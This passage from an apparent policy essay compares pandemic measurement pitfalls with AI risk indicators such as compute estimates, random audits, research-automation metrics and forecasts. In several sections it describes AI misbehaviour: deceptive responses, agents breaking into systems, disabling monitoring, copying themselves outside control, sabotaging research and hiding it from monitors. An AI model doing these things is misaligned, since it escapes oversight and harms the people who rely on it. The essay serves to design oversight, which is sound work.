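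The German estimate later changed again. *Reports of deaths are an exaggeration* found 101,505 excess deaths in a newer WHO dataset, fewer than the 115,537 COVID-19 deaths that German authorities had counted. But the corrections hardly changed the world total, and no reasonable baseline would eliminate the global gap of more than nine million between excess deaths and reported COVID-19 deaths.

### India's missing deaths

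India accounted for almost a third of the WHO's estimate of global excess deaths. The WHO estimated 4.74 million excess deaths there, with an interval of 3.31 to 6.45 million, compared with an official COVID-19 toll of about 480,000. It had data from only 17 of the country's 36 states and territories.

In a statement to the United Nations Statistical Commission, India's National Statistical Office (2022) asked the WHO not to release its excess mortality estimates until it had dealt with the office's concerns. The office called the WHO's data sources unreliable and objected to a "one size fits all" method. After the release, the health ministry complained in the Press Information Bureau's *Excess Mortality Estimates by WHO* (2022) that the WHO had used models although "authentic data" existed. According to The News Minute's *India saw over 20 lakh excess deaths in 2021*, the government meant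 its own register of deaths.

Some of this criticism was reasonable, since the WHO had to extrapolate from half the states to all of them. But the register eventually supported the WHO's estimate. In May 2025, several years late, the government published the figures for 2021. *Will the Government Finally Acknowledge the Scale of India's Covid-19 Tragedy?* (Gupta and Banaji, 2025) compares them with earlier years. India registered 7.6 million deaths in 2019, 8.1 million in 2020 and 10.2 million in 2021, about 3 million more over the two pandemic years than if deaths had stayed at the 2019 level.

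The true excess is higher because many Indian families do not register deaths. One official survey implies that the register captured 92% of deaths in 2019, which gives an excess of 3.3 million. Another, based on interviews with families, implies 71.6%, which gives 4.3 million. Gupta and Banaji prefer the second, partly because the first survey's estimates for several states are lower than the number of deaths registered there.

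Better registration could inflate the estimate of excess deaths. If the share of deaths registered had risen from 71.6% to 80% by 2021, the excess for that year would be about 2.1 million instead of 3.6 million. But better registration can't explain the figures for Gujarat, because the state already registered an estimated 91% of deaths. Registering the rest would have added only about 10%, while registrations in 2020 and 2021 averaged 35% above their 2019 level. In Gujarat, as in Uttar Pradesh, excess deaths were more than 20 times the reported COVID-19 deaths. Kerala, by contrast, had officially reported most of its excess deaths as COVID-19 deaths, so states sometimes looked worse on the dashboards only because they counted COVID-19 deaths more completely.

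Excess mortality is hard to distort through testing policy, but a government that keeps the death register can delay the data for years. Ferenci calls it the slowest indicator even without deliberate delay, because developed countries usually need about four weeks to produce usable figures.

### Virus in the sewers

Infected people shed the virus into the sewers whether or not they take a test. A treatment plant can sample its incoming sewage or sludge, and a laboratory can measure the concentration of the virus's genetic material. Rain dilutes sewage, so the concentration has to be adjusted for the amount of water:

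**virus per person = concentration × daily flow ÷ population served**

If a plant serves 100,000 people and receives 40 million litres a day containing 50,000 gene copies per litre, it receives 20 million copies per person per day. A storm that doubles the flow halves the concentration, but the number of copies per person stays the same.

The CDC adjusts wastewater readings for flow and population and also publishes a percentile that places each reading between the lowest and highest levels the plant has recorded. *Use of Wastewater Metrics to Track COVID-19 in the US* (Varkila, Montez-Rath and colleagues, 2023) compared this percentile with reported cases and hospital admissions in 268 counties from January to September 2022. It measured how often a county with a high case rate had a higher wastewater percentile than a county with a lower case rate, which would happen 50% of the time by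 chance.

In the first quarter, the figure was 95% for cases and 86% for hospital admissions two weeks later. Performance then fell to 84% in the second quarter and 72% in the third. Varkila and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to case counts missing people who had switched to home tests. The link with admissions weakened partly because vaccines and earlier infections kept more infected people out of hospital.

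That explanation is plausible, but the study couldn't confirm it without an independent measure of infections. Other evidence supports it, including Santillana and colleagues' finding that wastewater data agreed much better with their survey than with official case counts. *Predicting COVID-19 Incidence Using Wastewater Surveillance Data, Denmark, October 2021–June 2022* used wastewater to estimate how many cases Denmark would have found if it had kept testing at its January 2022 rate. Antibody studies suggested that testing had captured about 70% of infections early that year. The researchers combined this figure with their wastewater estimates and estimated that testing captured only about 15% of infections from April onward.

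Wastewater was much less useful for measuring short-term change. The CDC also published the percentage change over 15 days, which identified high case rates only 51–57% of the time, hardly better than guessing. This measure fluctuated widely, and combining it with the percentile added almost nothing. Trends are often more reliable than levels, but not when the readings are noisy and taken close together.

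Another weakness of the percentile is that it depends on the plant's own history. If a new wave reaches twice the previous record, a reading that used to be halfway up the scale drops to about a quarter of the way up. Plants that opened after the big winter wave of 2022 have no comparable peak in their records. Wastewater data also leave out households with septic tanks, most of which are rural. Scientists do not know precisely how much virus an infected person sheds, so the CDC advises against using wastewater to estimate the number of infections.

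### Chips and electricity

The closest AI counterpart to wastewater monitoring is tracking the hardware that AI runs on. Large AI systems need specialised chips, and those chips need electricity and cooling. Outsiders can estimate the amounts of all three without relying on companies to report how capable or safe their models are.

Epoch AI estimates chip sales from chipmakers' financial reports, company announcements and outside analysts. The basic step is to divide revenue by price. If a company earns $40 billion from a chip that costs between $30,000 and $40,000, it has sold between 1 million and 1.33 million. Multiplying the number of chips by each chip's speed gives total computing power. Uncertainty about the price carries over into the total, as does any error in splitting revenue between products. But unlike statements about AI-written code, listed companies' revenue figures are audited,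 and falsifying them is a crime.

Epoch AI assesses individual data centres using satellite images, permits and company statements. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment visible from above indicates how much power a building can support. This method can show that a site exists and roughly how large it is, but not whether its chips are training a model, running models for customers or idle.

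Epoch AI's autumn 2026 estimates cover three different quantities.

| Quantity | Estimate | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | Has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or 2.5-fold a year | *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) |
| Capacity of all chips sold to date to run AI agents | Grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 | *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) |
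| Power for computing equipment at Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre | 946 megawatts | *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) |

The first two growth rates are easy to confuse, but one describes new chip sales and the other the whole stock of chips. They also measure different abilities, since running agents well requires a chip to move data quickly as well as calculate quickly. Epoch AI attributes the faster growth in agent capacity largely to newer chips and expects that growth to slow.

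Efficiency gains make electricity use and chip sales less reliable indicators of AI capability. A company can double its computing power without using more electricity by replacing its chips with ones that do twice as much work per watt. Better algorithms produce more capability from the same computing power, which also makes legal compute thresholds less effective. If computing power grows 2.5-fold in a year and better methods make each calculation three times as useful, the combined growth is 7.5-fold. If hardware growth then slows to 1.5-fold while the methods improve fivefold, the combined growth is still 7.5-fold, although a chart of chip sales would show a marked slowdown.

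Researchers in Denmark could use antibody studies to estimate infections from the amount of virus in wastewater. Estimating AI capability from chips similarly requires continued testing of models, because any conversion between the two will go out of date. Hardware figures are still valuable for checking companies' claims. If a company announced a huge training project but owned too few chips to carry it out, outsiders would have reason to doubt it.

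### A random audit of real AI use

AI companies can use their existing records as a list for random sampling, whereas epidemiologists had to build such a list at great expense. An auditor could select tasks at random from these records and check how often a model lied, exceeded its permissions or helped with a crime.

OpenAI published a figure of roughly this kind when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to *Introducing GPT-5*, 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses were deceptive in a large set of conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic, down from 4.8% for the earlier model o3. These rates are better evidence about ordinary use than a score from an artificial test. But OpenAI chose the conversations, the definition of deception and the method of detecting it, and both models are now old.

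The detection method matters a great deal when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of bad responses and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If 2% of responses are bad, it flags 2.6% of the total. If the true rate halves to 1% in the next model, the monitor flags 1.8%, a fall of less than a third. People therefore have to check random samples of both flagged and unflagged responses to measure the monitor's errors.

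An outside auditor would first have the company finalize a complete list of the tasks its models performed in, say, one month. The list would include internal tasks, because the Medicare breach happened during internal training and evaluation, and a sample of customers' conversations could not have included it. The auditor would then select tasks at random and request their full records. Finalizing the list before the draw would keep the company from removing awkward records first. Two reviewers would then judge each task by a published definition without knowing which model had performed it.

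The auditor also needs to check whether the list is complete. She could run tasks on the company's models through ordinary customer accounts, then look for those tasks on the list. If only 190 of her 200 tasks appeared, about 5% of comparable customer tasks would be missing. For internal tasks, she could compare the list with records of computing time.

A sample of 10,000 tasks would be large enough to measure common misbehaviour. If 200 were bad, the estimate would be 2%, give or take about 0.3 percentage points. But reviewers would learn little about rare disasters from a sample of that size. If they found no serious cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. For a company whose models perform 100 million tasks a day, that rate would mean about 30,000 serious cases a day.

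The auditor can learn more from the same effort by sampling dangerous kinds of work more heavily and weighting the results afterwards, as REACT-1 did with under-represented groups. Suppose 1% of tasks are long agent tasks and the rest are short conversations. If she checks 5,000 of each and finds 100 bad agent tasks and five bad conversations, the rates are 2% and 0.1%. The weighted overall rate is about 0.12%, but the agent rate is more useful to anyone deciding how closely to supervise agents.

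An audit of records would not depend on people answering a letter, but it would still miss some users. Some customers have contracts that prevent the company from storing their data, and people who run an open model on their own computers leave no records with its developer. These users may differ from everyone else. The auditor should at least publish the share of tasks she could not examine, since a rate based on 60% of tasks may not hold for the other 40%. An audit that involves reading private conversations also requires strict rules about who sees them.

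### Trials, jobs and fraud

Audits measure what models do, but the public ultimately cares about what happens to people. A controlled trial can measure some of these effects by randomly assigning people to use AI or not. The group without AI provides the baseline, so researchers avoid the problem the WHO had in Germany, where it projected a baseline from past years.

Trials can also show how unreliable people's own reports are. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools in 246 tasks by 16 programmers. With AI, the programmers took 19% longer, yet they believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown does not measure the effect of today's systems. The gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust surveys in which staff estimate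 how much AI has sped up their work.

When METR tried to repeat the experiment, some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The programmers who gained the most from AI had the strongest reason to refuse, so those who declined probably differed from those who took part, as in REACT-1.

A trial's result also applies only to the kind of use it tests. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy for eight weeks moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. A government that knew only one of these results would badly misjudge how persuasive AI can be. Researchers also can't ethically run a trial to find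 out how often AI helps people build weapons.

Employment records cover whole economies and don't depend on anyone reporting an AI incident, but they bring back the baseline problem. To attribute a fall in hiring to AI, economists have to know how much hiring would have fallen anyway because of interest rates, trade or earlier over-hiring. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), a Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. The studies cover different countries and ask somewhat different questions, so both may be right.

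Crime figures are harder still to use. Police statistics miss frauds that victims never report. The Crime Survey for England and Wales avoids this problem by asking a random sample of people about their experiences, but victims usually can't tell whether AI wrote the message that deceived them. Analysts could instead estimate "excess fraud", the number of frauds above the earlier trend. But if a country expected 4 million frauds a year and that forecast could be wrong by 5%, AI would have to cause more than 200,000 extra frauds before the increase stood out.

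### No register of catastrophes

A death register records deaths even when nobody knows their cause, so India's uncounted COVID-19 deaths could be estimated years later from records that officials had collected for another purpose. An AI catastrophe that hasn't happened leaves no such records, so there are no excess deaths to calculate.

The absence of catastrophes so far is also weak evidence of safety. If the annual chance of a catastrophe were 45%, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through five years without one. At the usual 5% significance level, five years without a catastrophe can therefore rule out only annual risks above about 45%, and only if the risk stays the same each year. AI systems change too quickly for that assumption to hold.

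Researchers can count precursors, which are events that would probably come before a catastrophe or form part of one. Examples include an agent breaking into a computer system without permission, disabling its monitoring or copying itself to a machine outside the company's control. Researchers should count attempts as well as successes. If a company's agents attempt twice as many break-ins but better security halves their success rate, the number of successful break-ins stays the same even though the agents' behaviour has got worse.

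Aviation authorities also study near misses, but they can use a long record of crashes to work out which kinds matter most. AI has no such record, so a hundred unauthorised break-ins by agents might mean that a disaster is close, or that agents often exceed their permissions in ways that never become dangerous. Researchers can use the details of each case to argue for one interpretation, but they can't calculate how many precursors correspond to one catastrophe. They could at least use random audits to find out whether precursors are becoming more common, without waiting for companies to notice and disclose them.

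## Which AI indicators would withstand the same pressures

An accurate indicator is of little use if it doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Ivanković and colleagues asked 17 experts in health data to judge how "actionable" the 158 COVID-19 dashboards in their study were. An actionable dashboard met a specific need for information and reached the right people in a form they could understand. The experts scored the dashboards from 1 to 5, discussed their reasons in workshops and then revised their scores. They considered only 20 highly actionable.

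### What made a dashboard useful

Those 20 dashboards had seven features in common. Their designers knew their audience and kept the information manageable. They explained their sources and methods, showed policy changes alongside the trends, gave local figures and broke the data down by relevant population groups. They also used short explanations and visual cues to show what the numbers meant.

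*Exploring Changes to the Actionability of COVID-19 Dashboards* followed 26 Canadian dashboards from July to November 2020, as their teams added data and improved their charts. The number that showed testing rates such as positivity rose from 10 to 15, and the number that explained the quality of their data rose from 13 to 18. But only 10 stated a purpose, the same as in July, and only four named an audience, up from three.

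Neither study tested whether anyone made better decisions with the better dashboards, so the seven features are expert opinion. The first, knowing the audience, is still good advice for AI, because a company choosing safeguards and a student choosing a career need different numbers. The audience here is a government that must decide whether AI is becoming dangerous enough to require action.

### Six questions for an indicator

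The failures of pandemic indicators suggest six questions to ask about any AI indicator:

1. Is the definition fixed, or can people at least recalculate old figures when it changes?
2. Does effort change the number, so that more testing or searching looks like more risk?
3. How late is it?
4. Can it saturate?
5. Who gains by moving it?
6. Can an outsider reproduce it?

The table rates seven kinds of AI indicator. "Strong" means the indicator withstands the problem well. These ratings are judgements, and none of the researchers cited has endorsed them.

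| Indicator | Definition | Effort | Delay | Saturation | Incentives | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark scores | Strong | Fair | Fair | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Time horizons | Fair | Fair | Weak | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Incident counts | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak | Fair |
| Company-reported automation | Weak | Fair | Fair | Fair | Weak | Weak |
| Computing capacity | Strong | Fair | Fair | Strong | Fair | Strong |
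| Independent safety tests | Fair | Weak | Fair | Fair | Fair | Weak |
| Expert forecasts | Fair | Strong | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |

Public benchmarks have fixed questions, and anyone can rerun them on a released model. Scores vary somewhat with the tools and number of attempts a tester allows, and companies' best internal models may go unscored for months. Benchmarks get their two weak ratings because tests become too easy and developers have an interest in high scores.

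Measuring time horizons requires a continuing supply of new, longer tasks, and each new set changes the measure slightly. The result also depends on how well testers bring out a model's abilities. METR doesn't sell models, but developers can train theirs on similar tasks. Outsiders can reanalyse METR's results but can't rerun all of its tests. Delay gets the lowest rating because the chart went about six months in 2026 without a newer model.

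Incident counts have no upper limit, and readers can check the sources for each entry. But the total depends on what editors count as an incident, how hard they search and when companies disclose.

When companies report how much work they have automated, each company chooses the unit, the tasks and the publication date. It also holds the records and benefits from a convenient figure. Some measures of automation will also reach 100% much sooner than others.

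Computing capacity has the best ratings. It is measured in physical units, has no ceiling, and can be estimated by outsiders. Its other three ratings are only fair because the estimates lag behind construction and sales, a more thorough search can uncover more data centres, and companies like to announce big projects.

Independent safety testers have no model to sell, but they may need a company's goodwill to get access. Their results can arrive in time if testing starts before release. They can write harder scenarios once models pass the old ones, but this changes the measure. Differences in effort are a serious problem, because a team that attacks a model for ten weeks will find more weaknesses than one that attacks it for a day. Few outsiders have the access to repeat the work.

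Expert surveys can repeat a question word for word, although respondents may interpret it differently. Asking more people doesn't systematically push the answer up or down. But another panel may give a different answer, some forecasters have a stake in AI companies, and events can make a forecast outdated before it is published.

The most robust indicator in the table is one of the furthest removed from harm, while incident counts, which come closest to measuring harm, are among the least robust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the research organisation RAND in April 2026, also rates trends in computing power as a highly robust signal, but warns that computing power is necessary for AI capability, not sufficient. The height of a company's headquarters would get six strong ratings despite being irrelevant to AI risk, because the six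 questions don't test whether a number matters.

### Artificial canaries

Experts can decide which developments are worth measuring by working backwards from the outcome they fear. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a method for this, named after the birds miners used to detect bad air. Experts list milestones on the way to a major event, then draw an arrow from each milestone to any others it would make easier. The "canaries" are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that block the only route to something important.

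Suppose experts fear that an AI agent will keep running outside its developer's control. To do so, it would need to copy itself, obtain computing power and avoid detection. If being able to break into other organisations' computers would help with all three, that ability would have three outgoing arrows in a diagram of causes and be worth watching closely. An ability that helps with none of them, such as writing poetry, would not be a useful indicator of this risk.

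Cremer and Whittlestone applied the method to AI that matches an average adult in the abilities that economically relevant tasks require. They used interviews with 25 experts about what existing AI methods lacked, but drew the map of arrows themselves and called it far from definitive. One of their three canaries was flexible memory, the ability to store and reuse knowledge, which they thought would help AI systems keep learning. Flexible memory is sensible to watch, but it fails the first of the six questions because nobody could say on which day an AI system had acquired it. Somebody would have to turn it into a test, which could saturate or leak.

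Their other illustration was election manipulation. They assumed that clumsy language was holding back automated accounts on social media, since people stop chatting once they notice they are talking to a bot. Fluent chatbots became widely available soon afterwards. This shows the method's main limitation, which Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge: a warning helps only if enough time passes between the canary and the harm. They also worried that a good map of milestones could help developers reach them sooner.

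### Fourteen measures of research automation

By the same reasoning, the automation of AI research is an important early warning sign. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking it. Some measure how much of the research AI does, and others measure whether people can still oversee it.

| Metric | What it measures | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Research tests | How well AI does tasks such as replicating a paper | Companies or outside testers |
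| Team comparisons | Results of people, AI, and people working with AI | Companies or outside researchers |
| Oversight tests | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that a company's checks catch | Companies |
| Misalignment tests | AI systems' tendency to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Companies or outside testers |
| Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computation needed for a given result | Companies or outside researchers |
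| Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI speeds up their work | Companies or a contractor |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research and on directing or checking AI | Companies, possibly with outside software |
| Defects | Share of AI-produced work with faults, by level of human review | Companies |
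| Subversion incidents | AI systems' attempts to undermine real research | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments |
| Headcount and performance | Number of researchers and differences in their output | Companies; outsiders can estimate headcount |
| Use of computing power | Split between training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | Companies; outsiders can make rough estimates |
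| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Companies |

Metrics that depend on descriptions of events are probably the easiest to game. Researchers may play down AI's part in an important decision to protect their reputations. Staff can give the human approval that a permission list requires without looking at what they are approving. A company can reduce its reported number of subversion incidents by calling some of them misunderstandings, and the number also falls when an AI system hides its misbehaviour. Companies can also leave out weak test results or, as Chan and colleagues note, understate automation to avoid government intervention.

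Capital share is harder to manipulate because companies already keep the accounts, but it can still mislead. Suppose a company spends $600 million on computing for research and $400 million on everything else, a capital share of 60%. If the price of computing rises by half, the share rises to 69% without any additional automation. It would help to compare capital share with how the company divides its computing power between customers and its own research agents, since a price rise wouldn't by itself shift computing power toward the agents.

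Two metrics together can also reveal a danger that neither shows alone. A company that lets AI influence more of its high-stakes decisions may have good reason to trust its systems if the defect rate in AI-produced work is falling. If the defect rate is rising, the company is relying more on systems that need closer supervision.

Even accurate figures may give little warning of a sudden acceleration. Suppose AI takes over work that used to fill 95% of the time in a research project, and does it almost instantly. The project then runs 20 times as fast, limited by the remaining human work. At 98%, it runs 50 times as fast. A chart of automation would show a rise of only three percentage points, while the speed of research more than doubled.

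### Reporting to governments

Companies would keep most of these figures private unless persuaded or forced to report them. RAND's review recommends that companies start monitoring research automation now, in standard formats, so that they could share the data later even if it stays private in the near term. The review says companies will probably be reluctant to act alone, so it suggests voluntary industry commitments or information-sharing agreements arranged by governments.

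*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) goes further, urging policymakers to consider mandatory standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. The paper, whose authors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, finds that existing laws either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators to report.

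The paper groups the information by purpose. Some of it would help estimate whether automated research could cause an "intelligence explosion", in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less. Other figures, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces, would show whether one was starting. The rest concerns oversight, including incidents involving internal systems and the procedures for deciding how widely to use them.

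The first group includes data for estimating the return to research effort, *r*. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, provided nothing else limits it. Estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but they rely on limited historical data. To improve them, researchers need to know how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research, which benchmarks cannot measure.

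Any reporting rule also needs to specify which indicator companies report. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that AI's share of approved code had passed 80% by May 2026, and that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. A company free to report just one of these could pick either the series that has little room left to rise or the one that has just begun to rise.

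RAND's approach could begin sooner because it doesn't need a new law, and its standard formats would be useful under either proposal. But the company with the most alarming figures has the strongest reason not to volunteer them, so mandatory reporting is the better long-term choice. Chan, Winter and colleagues also suggest placing outside auditors inside some companies, much as the US nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants. These auditors could notice when a report leaves something out.

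Governments should be careful with the industry-wide totals that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests as a possible way to protect company secrets. If four companies have automated 20% of their research and a fifth has automated 90%, the average is 34%. The public could reasonably see only the average, but regulators need each company's figure, because an intelligence explosion could begin at a single company.

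### How wording changes a forecast

Expert forecasts can give a government an estimated date, which the other indicators can't. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports answers from April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The table compares these answers with the same panel's answers about software tasks and with a 2023 survey of AI researchers that RAND's review describes.

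| Milestone | Respondents | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take experts eight hours or more | Superforecasters, 2026 | 2028 |
| Same milestone | Experts, 2026 | 2030 |
| Most panel members agree that AGI exists | Superforecasters, 2026 | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Same milestone | Experts, 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Machines outperform people at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
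| Full automation of labour | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

The AI researchers' two medians are 69 years apart. Full automation requires developers to build the technology and businesses to adopt it, but the need for adoption alone hardly explains the gap. How a question is framed also affects the answers.

The institute's definition of AGI is demanding. A commercially available system must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A system that fell short in just one occupation, or cost six times as much as people, wouldn't count. Either system could transform the economy or carry out a major cyberattack long before it met the definition, so a government that treats 2050 as its deadline for preparing would be seriously mistaken.

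Leaving out the condition "if it happens before 2100" also makes the forecast look about seven years earlier. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100. If it does, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That happens roughly halfway between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057. This is an approximation, since medians from different questions don't combine exactly.

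The question also requires forecasters to predict the panel's future opinion, because AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that it has. In an earlier survey with a similar design, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. It revised its report after a reader objected to how it had presented the answers, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The share of the panel expected to choose an answer is easy to confuse with the probability that most of the panel will choose it. If everyone is sure that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid", the expected share is 30%, but the chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid" is close to zero.

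The scenarios were also open to dispute. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* compares a sentence in the slow scenario with a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that a general household robot would arrive in mid-2032. A respondent who agreed with Metaculus might have thought that progress would be slower than even the slow scenario described.

Short-range forecasts can be checked, and recent ones have tended to be too cautious. The institute's experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that benchmark results had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. RAND's review describes an experiment from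 2021 to 2023 in which superforecasters underestimated progress more than the other groups.

These errors also make forecasts useful as a baseline, like expected deaths in measures of excess mortality. A government can compare AI results with what forecasters expected a year earlier. If results keep arriving early, it should bring its own plans forward, even if it doesn't know when AGI will arrive.

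### A small set with different weaknesses

No indicator passes on all six questions, so a government needs several that are unlikely to fail together. If four indicators each have a 20% chance of misleading it and their errors are independent, the chance that all four mislead it is 0.16%. If all four mislead it only when the same data source is wrong, the chance is still 20%. For tests, RAND's review similarly recommends a portfolio of methods that "degrade at different rates".

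The following five would make a reasonable first set:

| Indicator | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Outside estimates of computing capacity | Misses improvements in methods |
| Long tasks that an outside tester keeps private | May not resemble real work |
| Share of a fixed sample of real research tasks that AI completes unaided, checked by an auditor | Depends on company records and eventually saturates |
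| Rate of serious misbehaviour in a random audit of real AI use | Too few cases to measure rare disasters |
| Detailed incident reports | Depend on searching and disclosure |

Keeping the sample of research tasks fixed prevents staff from changing the result by giving AI harder work. The auditor would have to introduce new tasks before the old ones became too easy, and run both sets for a while. Expert forecasts aren't in the set of indicators because forecasters base their answers partly on the other indicators, so their forecasts add little independent evidence. They work better as the baseline.

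When two of these indicators disagree, the disagreement is a clue about which one has gone wrong or what has changed.

| Disagreement | Likely explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Private test results rise, but AI completes no more of the research tasks | The tests are too tidy, or real work has a bottleneck | Where AI fails on the research tasks |
| Computing capacity slows down, but private test results keep rising | Developers have found better methods | Whether legal compute thresholds are now too high |
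| Incident reports double, but the audited misbehaviour rate stays flat | More people use AI, or editors search harder | Hours of use and how each incident came to light |
| Incident reports fall, but the audited misbehaviour rate rises | Companies disclose less, or reports are late | Companies' internal incident records |
| AI completes more research tasks, but private test results rise no faster | Human decisions or computing power limit progress | How researchers spend their time |

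The fourth pattern is the most worrying because someone who followed only published incidents would think AI was becoming safer while it was becoming more dangerous.

People will interpret such patterns more honestly if they say beforehand what they would conclude from them. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar in a pilot survey, asking eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, if certain hypothetical observations came true. A government could ask its advisers similar questions about each row of the table. Advisers who have already agreed on what a result would mean can't easily reinterpret it if it proves inconvenient.

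### Choosing the convenient number

One danger of using five indicators is that politicians and companies get five chances to find the number they want. If a government watches 20 independent indicators, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any quarter, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm that quarter. Someone who wants restrictions could quote that indicator, while an opponent could quote any of the others.

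Somebody still has to choose a single headline number, and may do so out of public view. The better protection is to choose a small set of indicators in advance, publish them all on the same day and agree on a rule for acting on them.

Suppose each of the five indicators gives a false alarm in 5% of quarters and detects a dangerous acceleration 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the rules compare as follows.

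| Rule for starting an official review | Chance of a false alarm per quarter | Chance of detecting a real acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen indicator sounds an alarm | 5% | 60% |
| Any of the five sounds an alarm | 23% | 99% |
| At least two of the five sound an alarm | 2% | 91% |

The two-alarm rule is better than a single indicator in both respects. Real indicators would never be completely independent, so the advantage would be smaller in practice, and it would disappear if all five relied on one company's records.

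An alarm should start a review within a fixed time but shouldn't trigger restrictions automatically. RAND's review recommends concrete triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research, but cautions against automatic "trip wires". Policy didn't change dramatically when AI systems passed professional exams and reached other milestones that once seemed remarkable. The right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully specify in advance.

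After the review, the government could still decide to do nothing, as long as it publishes its reasons. A minister could quote only the most reassuring of the five numbers, but the other four would appear on the same page.
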